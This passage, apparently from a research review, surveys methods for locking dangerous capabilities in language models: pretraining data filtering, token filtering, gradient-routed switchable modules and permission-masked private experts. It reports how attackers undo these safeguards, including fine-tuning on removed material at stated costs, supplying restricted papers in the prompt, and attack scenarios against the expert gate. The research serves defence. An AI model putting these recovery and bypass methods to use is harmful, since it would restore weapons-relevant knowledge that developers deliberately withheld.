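The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This material was close to ideal for an attacker because it included the papers the test questions were based on. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats.

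Unlike an unlearned model, a filtered model has to learn the subject, which takes more data. But it can still learn it, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be the harder part, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to put together. The strength of the lock therefore depends heavily on how easily an attacker can find the missing texts. An attacker can still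 download published virology papers that were filtered out of the training data.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Anthropic published a test on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and the other on the same number of documents from the unfiltered data.

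Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The filtered model showed no significant drop on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology. These results are for one filtering threshold, and Anthropic found that filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

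The team compared six classification methods on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but running it on the whole dataset would have taken too much computation. So the team scanned the dataset with a small fine-tuned model that had done almost as well. When Claude then checked the documents this model flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to compare the classifiers.

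Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt for future work. Their experiment supports the claim that filtering can be selective, but it gives no evidence of how well the effect withstands an attack.

### What research in 2026 added

Removing whole documents misses short passages on a forbidden subject inside documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may be a term from medicine or computer security. Training then ignored the loss on medical tokens, and in a second version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

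A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answered a question about bone cysts by calling them a type of bacteria. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found the same in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

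The evidence on fine-tuning is less favourable to document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method, while undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a document-filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

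This is about 3,000 times less than the fine-tuning in Deep Ignorance, but that study tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical text. A model can probably lower that loss a good deal by learning how medical papers are written, before it learns many of the facts in them. Glarou and Jaggi's model was also much smaller.

Glarou and Jaggi then made the filtered model harder to teach. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that changed the weights to raise the loss on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as before, and the method did little damage to the model's general ability. But on medical questions, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. O'Brien and colleagues had instead added documents full of false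 biology, which often raised their models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help scientists predict how proteins behave. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

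The average also hid large differences between viruses. When the task was to predict the effects of mutations, most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while there was almost no drop for the family that includes influenza.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still read that information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

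The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, stopped them from using the abstract. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

The questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mainly measured whether a model could find an answer in text it was given. Working out why a virus culture keeps dying may require combining several papers and applying them to an unfamiliar case. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model. This is less reassuring if the model can find and apply papers that the user would not understand.

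For a closed model, the same ability could be useful for authorisation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give everyone a filtered model and let it consult a database of dual-use material only when it is working for a trusted user. The virology laboratory would get answers based on the restricted papers, while the anonymous user's requests would never reach the database. A rules engine could control access to the database, as it does for patient records. The quality of the laboratory's answers would depend on how well the model could use papers it had not trained on.

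### Working out what is missing

A capable model may be able to derive the contents of the missing papers from permitted material. There is some evidence of this in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on Evo 2's activations, using 37 examples, predicted the virulence of influenza A strains 77% better than the best probe on a general language model. The paper concludes that Evo 2 had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering. However, there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the filter had removed.

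Researchers do not know how often this happens in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective as models grow, then less effective once models can learn a subject from a few examples that slipped through the filter or appeared in the prompt.

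The issue also came up under a LessWrong post in which Roland and colleagues presented their modular method, which imitates filtering. A commenter asked whether the method would still be useful once models could keep learning and re-derive whatever they lacked. The reply was that the same doubt applies to data filtering, but that both would still be useful. If a user fills the prompt with virology so that the model can work out how to build a weapon, the developer of a closed model can monitor that material and intervene before the model answers. The user also has to pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens, which would be unnecessary if it had already been trained on the subject.

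The first argument depends on a filter that has to judge free text, which is difficult, although a long prompt about virology gives the filter far more information than a single question does. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about models that have to reason at length about a subject they never learned, because a classifier can read the reasoning. Neither protection exists for open weights, because no developer is monitoring how the model is used. The argument about computation still applies to open weights, but it weakens as processing long prompts gets cheaper.

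### Knowledge and general skill

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, such as the mutations that make a particular virus spread through the air. A model is unlikely to learn these from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biology but has done poorly against toxic language, which requires no specialist facts. They tested another team's model that had been trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

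Programming is harder to leave out because so much permitted work depends on it. Suppose a developer wants a model that can repair the hospital's patient-record software but cannot write an exploit for it. A filter could remove published accounts of particular attacks. But repairing the software requires knowledge of how it handles memory and unexpected input, and the same knowledge helps in writing an exploit. Removing every text that teaches this would make the model a poor programmer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate.

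Rathi and Radford recognise the same limit in their own method. Their classifier identifies tokens about medicine as a proxy for the tokens that make a model better at medicine, some of which may look unrelated to the subject. Setting the filter to remove more tokens also made their models worse at everything else.

In the case of the failing virus culture, filtering can remove facts about the virus and the cells it grows in. The model could still interpret an experiment, compare possible causes and suggest a test, because it also learns these skills from ordinary biology.

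### One training run for each set of permissions

A filtered model has the same capabilities for every user, so verified authorisation needs more than one model. Roland and colleagues use the term "capability profile" for the set of capabilities that a user may use. With filtering alone, each profile needs its own training run, so a company that grants access to four subjects separately would need 16 runs, one for each combination.

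One run in Deep Ignorance took about 15,600 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues use, it would cost about $63,000, and sixteen runs would cost about $1 million. The models were small by commercial standards, and Roland and colleagues consider the approach prohibitively expensive for the largest ones.

Rathi and Radford propose a cheaper arrangement for a single restricted subject. The company trains a filtered model for the public, then continues training a copy on the removed material for trusted users. Their experiments suggest that this further training would be reasonably efficient for the developer but quite expensive for an attacker. With four subjects, the company could start all sixteen versions from one filtered model. But it would have to train fifteen of them further and keep every version available, even those that only a few laboratories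 use.

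## Training switchable modules for separate capabilities

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are meant to provide all the capability profiles a company needs from one training run. The model trains on all the data, but the software directs most of what the model learns about each restricted subject into a separate module. The operator can then turn on the virology module for a virology laboratory and leave it off for anonymous users.

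Roland and colleagues published the method in July 2026. They developed it at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic. The method builds on two earlier ways of controlling where a network learns.

### Directing what a network learns

In the forward pass of each training step, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradient, a number for each parameter that determines its next update. In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter.

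In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) modify the backward pass by multiplying parts of the gradient by masks that depend on the text. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it. When the model trains on a virology paper, for example, the whole network still helps to predict the text, but the masks limit which parts learn from it. After training, the developer deletes the part that learned the unwanted subject.

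The team tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units damaged the whole model, and the loss rose even more on ordinary web text than on virology papers. The team repaired the damage with 32 steps of training on web text, then tested the model with a very weak attack, retraining it on two virology examples. The loss on virology papers remained 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. The increase on virology papers was almost as large (0.171) when the team excluded the 20 tokens from the calculation, so the units had learned more about virology than those tokens alone.

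In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of the parameters in every layer for biology. Biology articles could update only the reserved parameters. While training on some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

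They compared the result with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well on each subject. A high percentage means poor performance, and a negative percentage means the model did better than the ordinary one.

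| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but it caused a small loss of general knowledge. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, recovered its knowledge of biology in only 50 steps. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training data.

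This version would be of little use to an authorised laboratory, though, because the model was already poor at biology before the team deleted the reserved parameters, with a figure of 85%. The team could reduce this to 30% by reserving more units and letting biology articles also update some shared weights, but deletion then removed less, giving 88% instead of 99%. Access control requires a model to perform well with the module on and badly with it off, and these aims conflict.

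### A layer with four modules

GRAM adds its modules to the MLP step of every transformer layer. In the main experiment, each layer has a core MLP with 6,400 units and four modules with 640 units each, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of the layer is

h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m₅·E₅(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the layer, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. The output is therefore the sum of the outputs of the core and whichever modules are on.

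Suppose a toy layer represents each token with two numbers, and the blocks would produce these outputs for a token in the question about the failing virus culture:

| Block | Output | Switch for the laboratory | Switch for the anonymous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | (2.0, −1.0) | 1 | 1 |
| Virology | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear physics | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | 0 |
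| Lisp | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |

For the laboratory, the layer's output is (2.0 + 0.5, −1.0 + 1.5), or (2.5, 0.5). For the anonymous user, it is the core's output alone, (2.0, −1.0). The same happens in all 24 layers, so the differences accumulate.

The operator sets GRAM's switches, and the prompt has no effect on them. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router that chooses modules based on the text. The operator could set the switches with a rules engine that checks the laboratory's credentials, which makes GRAM a structural gate.

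The switches can also take values between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues turned a module up gradually, performance on its subject rose steadily to about the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed the same. An operator could use this to give some customers partial access.

### What each batch of text updates

Every batch of training text carries a label, either core or one of the four restricted subjects. The label determines which parts of the network run and which parts learn:

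| Batch | Active in the forward pass | Updated in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything that was active |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |

"The core" here includes all the shared parameters, such as those in the attention steps, as well as the core MLPs.

Two probabilities set how often "sometimes" is in the table. Auxiliary spread is the chance that a batch on a restricted subject also updates the core. In the main experiment it was 0.5, so 100 virology batches would update the virology module 100 times and the core about 50 times. A higher spread lets the core learn more from virology papers, which improves the model with the module on but leaves it with more virology knowledge when the module is off.

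Core robustness is the chance that a batch of core text also activates a module. The main experiment sets it to 0.2, so about 20 of every 100 core batches would run with a module on, or about five for each of the four modules. If core batches never activated a module, the modules would never process core text during training, and turning on the virology module would make the model worse at everything else.

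The developer can also show the model restricted text more often than it occurs in the data. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues sampled restricted text three or four times as often and used less core text to keep total computation the same.

### The compute ratio

A rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.7 is hard to interpret because the last small improvements in training take much more computation than the first ones. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training time. They take an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data, as a baseline and record its loss throughout training. For any other model, they then ask how many steps the baseline needed to reach the same loss:

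compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology papers follows the curve 10 × steps^(−0.15). After 10,000 steps the baseline finishes with a loss of 2.51. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.70, which the baseline reached after about 6,180 steps. The compute ratio is 6,180 ÷ 10,000, or 0.62.

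An ideal locked model would score at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on removed ones. In this example, a score of 0.62 means the loss is only 7.5% higher than the baseline's. On average, the model gives the correct next token a probability about 17% lower than the baseline does.

Shilov and colleagues also converted loss into computation to get the percentages in the Wikipedia experiment, but they did so with models of different sizes and on different data, so their 99% is not comparable with a compute ratio for GRAM.

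### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million short children's stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics as restricted: deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained a GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five filtered models. Four of these each kept one restricted topic, and the fifth kept none.

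One test story begins with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien in his yard. With the module off, the model wrote that Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model that had never trained on alien stories also wrote about a robot.

The compute ratios, averaged over the different profiles, were:

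| Method | The other 44 topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did almost exactly as well as filtering overall, though results for individual topics could differ more. With only the alien module on, for example, the ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61, against 0.65 for the matching filtered model. The unlearning method MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and fine-tuning on 128 sequences per topic reversed nearly all of that removal.

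LoRA appears to remove the most, but its model was weaker on every kind of story. Dividing each method's score on removed topics by its score on the other 44 topics gives about 0.82 for both GRAM and LoRA.

Roland and colleagues also varied the two probabilities using the stories. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed ones. At a spread of 1, fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 0.97, so the modules no longer gave much protection.

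With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on the other 44 topics with every module off but only 0.87 with one on. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, some module was active for every core batch, so the core came to depend on having one, and its score with every module off fell to 0.79.

The method also worked with more modules. When the team increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20, retained topics stayed at about 0.9. Removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly as each module received less text.

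### Dual-use subjects

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and real text. The core was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, and each restricted subject had about 40 million tokens. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The core text included general scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so a model could not do better on virology just by learning how scientific papers look.

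GRAM again performed about as well as filtering did on core text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. In a sentence about dormant herpes virus, which Roland and colleagues chose as an illustration, turning the module off raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral" and barely changed it on grammatical words.

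In the fine-tuning test, the attacker could make up to 200 passes over half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, whereas MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The comparison with MaxEnt is the best support for using modules, because MaxEnt had to suppress virology in weights that already contained it, while GRAM had placed most of it in parameters that the team could turn off.

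Filtering took five training runs to produce the five profiles, while GRAM needed only one, with the same total computation as the baseline. The company would have to store about 197 million extra parameters for the four modules, roughly a quarter of the original model's size, but each request would run only the modules switched on for it.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, using more training data for larger models. They tested one profile, which retained virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the ratio for removed subjects fell, and fine-tuning restored less of the removed capability.

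They suggest that a small model spends most of its training on general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned these, so more of its later progress on nuclear physics has to come from nuclear physics papers. Leaving those papers out, or turning off the module that learned from them, therefore removes a larger share of the model's progress.

The improvement under fine-tuning is partly due to the design of the test. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, while the original training data grew about a hundredfold. The attacker's sample therefore shrank from more than a fifth of the baseline's training data in that subject for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to affect the result. An attacker who scaled up the data along with the model might recover much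 more.

Each model of 2 billion parameters or more had only one run, so we can't tell how much those results would vary. The largest GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the software combined updates from small batches, and they treat the result as an anomaly. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the ratio for retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed subjects almost unchanged. The performance an authorised user gets therefore depends a good deal on details of the training software.

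### LoRA adapters on a filtered model

LoRA is a simpler way to build such a model. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, then trains a separate adapter for each restricted subject, mixing in some core text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this did about as well as GRAM with the same training computation and number of extra parameters per subject.

The architecture of the added modules seems to matter little. Results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, or when they replaced the other method's adapters with small MLPs. The important difference between the methods is whether the modules are trained alongside the core or after it.

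LoRA also prevents text labelled as virology from ever updating the frozen base, an advantage that the compute ratio does not capture. In GRAM's main experiment, about half of the virology batches did update the core. A developer using LoRA therefore has the same reason as with filtering to believe that the base lacks the subject, while a developer using GRAM has to rely entirely on tests.

GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once. A laboratory that studies viruses and writes its own security software, for example, might need two modules. Roland and colleagues compared turning on virology alone with turning on all four subjects. GRAM's virology score stayed the same, although its training had never activated all four modules for labelled text. With four LoRA adapters attached, performance fell on every subject. Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for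 the difference.

If modules combine reliably, four of them give 16 capability profiles from one training run. The comparison does not cover combinations of two or three subjects, so a company would have to test any it wanted to sell.

The experiment may also have favoured LoRA, because each restricted subject had little text and the model went through it only once. Earlier research suggests that adapters may be too small to absorb a subject when the training is longer. A frontier model would presumably learn from far more than 40 million tokens of virology, so LoRA's results may not hold at that scale.

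### Missing labels

Both methods depend on knowing which documents concern virology, and a developer sorting billions of pages will miss some. If a filter overlooks a virology paper, the model learns from it. The same happens with LoRA, because the overlooked paper goes into the base model's training data.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on data with half of the labels removed. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as core text, while GRAM activated and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch. With all modules off, the compute ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. GRAM was slightly worse on core text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. It also needed much smaller modules to perform well in this setting.

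This is surprising, since nothing in GRAM's training stops an unlabelled virology paper from changing the core. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same effect and proposed an explanation that they call absorption:

1. Labelled virology papers create features in the module that help to predict virology.
2. These features are also active when the model processes an unlabelled virology paper, so its predictions are already fairly good.
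3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features again.

In one experiment that supports absorption, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the shared parameters. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish text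 produced stronger updates in the reserved parameters than in the others, even without masks.

Absorption can only work if the module is large enough to hold the dangerous facts. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post in favour of the method, warns that a model will otherwise store them elsewhere. A commenter objected that the method also reduces general performance somewhat, which may deter a company competing to have the best model from using it.

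The half-labelled experiment removed labels at random, so each module was still trained on labelled examples of every kind of document. But real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier that never recognised virology in veterinary manuals would leave the module without labelled examples of that kind, and absorption might be weaker. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem.

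*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since tested gradient routing with monitors that have systematic blind spots, in models of up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. Its experiments concern removing unwanted behaviour from pretrained models, so they do not show how well GRAM would separate virology using a biased classifier.

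### How much of the capability remains

A ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines means that the model does as well as an ordinary one 61% of the way through its training, so the capability is weakened but still present. Most of what remains probably comes from the other stories, since the filtered model scored 0.65 without training on any story labelled as about deadlines. General biology would presumably help with the failing virus culture in the same way. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

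The compute ratio can also fall as models grow, even while they become more dangerous, because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and larger baselines are better at virology. Roland and colleagues point out that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. A company that cares about what an anonymous user could do with the model therefore needs to measure that directly.

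GRAM's main results are all measurements of next-token loss. Loss usually predicts how well a model will do on practical tasks, but a model might predict the text of virology papers badly and still give good advice about a laboratory culture, or the reverse. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for tests such as WMDP to be informative. Commercial-sized models could be tested on questions like the laboratory's, but nobody has trained one with GRAM.

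The fine-tuning test also leaves open how many tokens would restore a subject completely. In the Wikipedia experiment, it took 92 million.

It is also not known whether the separation survives instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the example answers in that training include virology, the core could learn what only the module was supposed to contain. Routing those answers to the module might prevent this, but Roland and colleagues have not tested instruction tuning. They say it could either strengthen or erode the separation.

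Like any switch in the serving software, GRAM's switches protect against misuse by people who can only query the model, but not against theft of the complete model. A developer could delete the restricted modules before releasing the model openly.

Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring how strongly a module activates, which would show when a request draws on the restricted subject. An operator could then notice, for example, that an account approved for vaccine research had started using the nuclear physics module.

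Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models. Roland and colleagues expect this to take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. The modules also have to be in place from the start of pretraining, so a company cannot use GRAM to lock a model it has already trained.

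## Blocking private experts before the router chooses

A company that has already trained its model can still lock capabilities it adds later. Huang and Singh, two independent researchers, tested this in an August 2026 preprint. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, and added 16 private experts to each of its last two layers. They trained only these experts and the small router that chooses among them, using examples of software tool use.

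The router in a mixture of experts scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. In the two modified layers, a yes-or-no value from outside the prompt, which a rules engine could supply, first determines which experts are available to the router.

### The mask

The software adds a second number, the mask, to each expert's score before the router picks. The mask is 0 for an eligible expert and minus infinity for any other. Suppose a layer has two public and two private experts, and the router picks the one with the highest score (real layers pick several):

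| Expert | Router's score | After a "no" | After a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 1.2 | 1.2 | −∞ |
| Public B | 0.3 | 0.3 | −∞ |
| Private C | 2.5 | −∞ | 2.5 |
| Private D | 0.9 | −∞ | 0.9 |

Without a mask, the router would pick C for everyone. With the mask, it picks A after a "no" and C after a "yes". A prompt can influence the router's scores, but even if an attacker found one that raised C's score to 1,000, adding minus infinity would still give minus infinity. A finite penalty, such as 100, would not stop that attacker.

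The software blocks private experts before the router chooses. If it instead cancelled forbidden choices afterwards, the token in this example would have no expert.

An authorised request uses only private experts in these two layers. The attention steps and all other layers are the same for every request.

The software allows access to private experts only if the field `allow_private` contains the Boolean value true. It denies access if the field contains the text "true", a number or a list, or if the field is misspelt or missing. A malformed field therefore cannot let a request through, whereas an error in one of Cedar's forbid policies can.

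Servers often process several requests together, so each request in a batch has its own mask. They also save intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Results saved for an authorised user may come from private experts, so the software labels them and does not reuse them for a request with a different permission.

### Three claims and their evidence

Huang and Singh make three claims, which they test separately:

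1. An unauthorised request runs no private expert.
2. Training changes only the private parameters.
3. The private experts improve performance on a stated set of tasks.

Sixty-four attack scenarios tested whether unauthorised requests could run private experts. In some, the prompt included a claim to a higher rank or the names of the private tools. Others used malformed permission fields, mixed allowed and denied requests in one batch, or paired a denied request with an authorised user's saved results. The scenarios produced 152 decisions, including 96 denials, and no private expert ran after a denial.

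This result came from the routing software's own log, which might have been wrong. The researchers therefore attached independent counters, called hooks, to the private experts. The hooks recorded 11,616 rows of input, each holding the numbers for one token sent to one expert. The total in the log was the same.

The 96 denials test whether the surrounding software applies the mask correctly. They don't estimate a failure rate, since the mask gives a forbidden expert no chance of being picked. Such tests can miss a bug, and Huang and Singh say their audit is not a formal proof.

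To test the claim about training, they calculated a fingerprint of the public weights, a short code that should change if any weight does. The fingerprint was the same before and after each of three training runs, and all 32 private experts had received tokens and updates.

Both results depend on a lot of trusted software, including the identity service, the code that turns permissions into masks, the routing code and the manager of saved results. An attacker who compromises any one of these can defeat the gate. Anderson's panel wanted a checker small enough to test completely, and the software that serves a large model is presumably much bigger. Huang and Singh did not examine whether response times or memory use could reveal anything to an attacker.

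### A switched-off adapter that still ran

LoRA would be a simpler way to add the same training. Huang and Singh trained a LoRA adapter on the same data. It had almost exactly as many parameters as the private experts, and they later put it behind a switch controlled by the same kind of permission.

When the switch was off, the hooks still counted 1,225 calls to parts of the adapter. The count should have been zero, although it was only 0.04% of the 2.9 million calls made with the switch on. When the researchers turned the adapter back on, it reproduced its earlier answers exactly, so testing only its answers would not have revealed the problem.

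The stray calls may come from a fault in this implementation. If the software never attached the adapter to a denied request, it could not call the adapter. The result therefore supports counting what actually runs more than it supports choosing experts over adapters.

### How much the private experts helped

The evidence that the private experts improve performance is mixed:

| Model and test | Problems | Public model | Private experts on |
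|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ToolMind (similar to the training data) | 100 | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen, ToolFailBench (from another source) | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, sealed test with complex constraints | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ToolMind | 100 | 9% | 36% |

On Qwen's ToolMind test, the gain was five problems. It is significant in the one-sided test that Huang and Singh chose in advance (p = 0.031) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test (p = 0.0625). The gain on ToolFailBench is more convincing. Three language models graded the answers without being told which system had produced them, and their grades also showed a large gap, of 18.7 percentage points.

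The sealed test detected no benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.75 to +2.5 percentage points. The researchers do not know why the gains vary so much. The two ToolMind tests were close to the training data, which may have helped, but that does not explain the large gain on ToolFailBench.

Applying the mask for authorised users before training the private experts lowered the ToolFailBench score to 46.7%, below the public model's score, so training had to make up for that loss. The matched LoRA adapter scored 70.7%, almost as high as the trained experts.

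A denied user of the modified system scored 54.7% on ToolFailBench, compared with 50.7% for the public model, although no private expert had run. The two sets of answers differed in 99 of 100 cases. The team had generated them in separate batches, which can cause tiny numerical differences, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. An authorised user scored 17.3 percentage points higher than a denied user.

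The gate controlled the added parameters exactly, but a denied user could still solve more than half of these problems. Huang and Singh warn operators never to market a denial as proof that a user cannot draw out the underlying capability.

A developer could lock the capability itself by adding the private experts to a base model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues added LoRA adapters to such a model, but Huang and Singh did not test one with private experts.

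### Non-interference

Even if a forbidden expert never runs, its training data may influence the answer. Suppose a hospital trains one expert on cancer notes, another on surgical notes and a third on psychiatric notes, and trains a single router on all three. A clinician without access to psychiatric notes never runs the psychiatric expert. But those notes helped set the router's weights, so they can affect which of the other two experts runs and how much it contributes.

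Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, set a requirement that rules this out. It adapts non-interference, a principle from computer security dating from 1982, under which changing secret data must never change the results that someone without access can observe. For a language model, the requirement is:

if D and D′ agree on every domain in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every prompt x

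Here D and D′ are two possible training sets, divided into domains such as the hospital's three kinds of notes. The set a contains the domains the user may access, and M_D(a, x) is the set of output probabilities that a model trained on D gives this user for prompt x. If the hospital replaced every psychiatric note with a recipe and retrained the model, the clinician would still get exactly the same probabilities.

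By this definition, the private training data should not influence denied requests in Huang and Singh's system, because those requests use only experts and router weights that training on that data never changed. The definition covers only the protected data, so a model can meet it and still have learned the same facts from another source.

Tiwari and colleagues start with a frozen model that has learned only from public data. Their design then works as follows:

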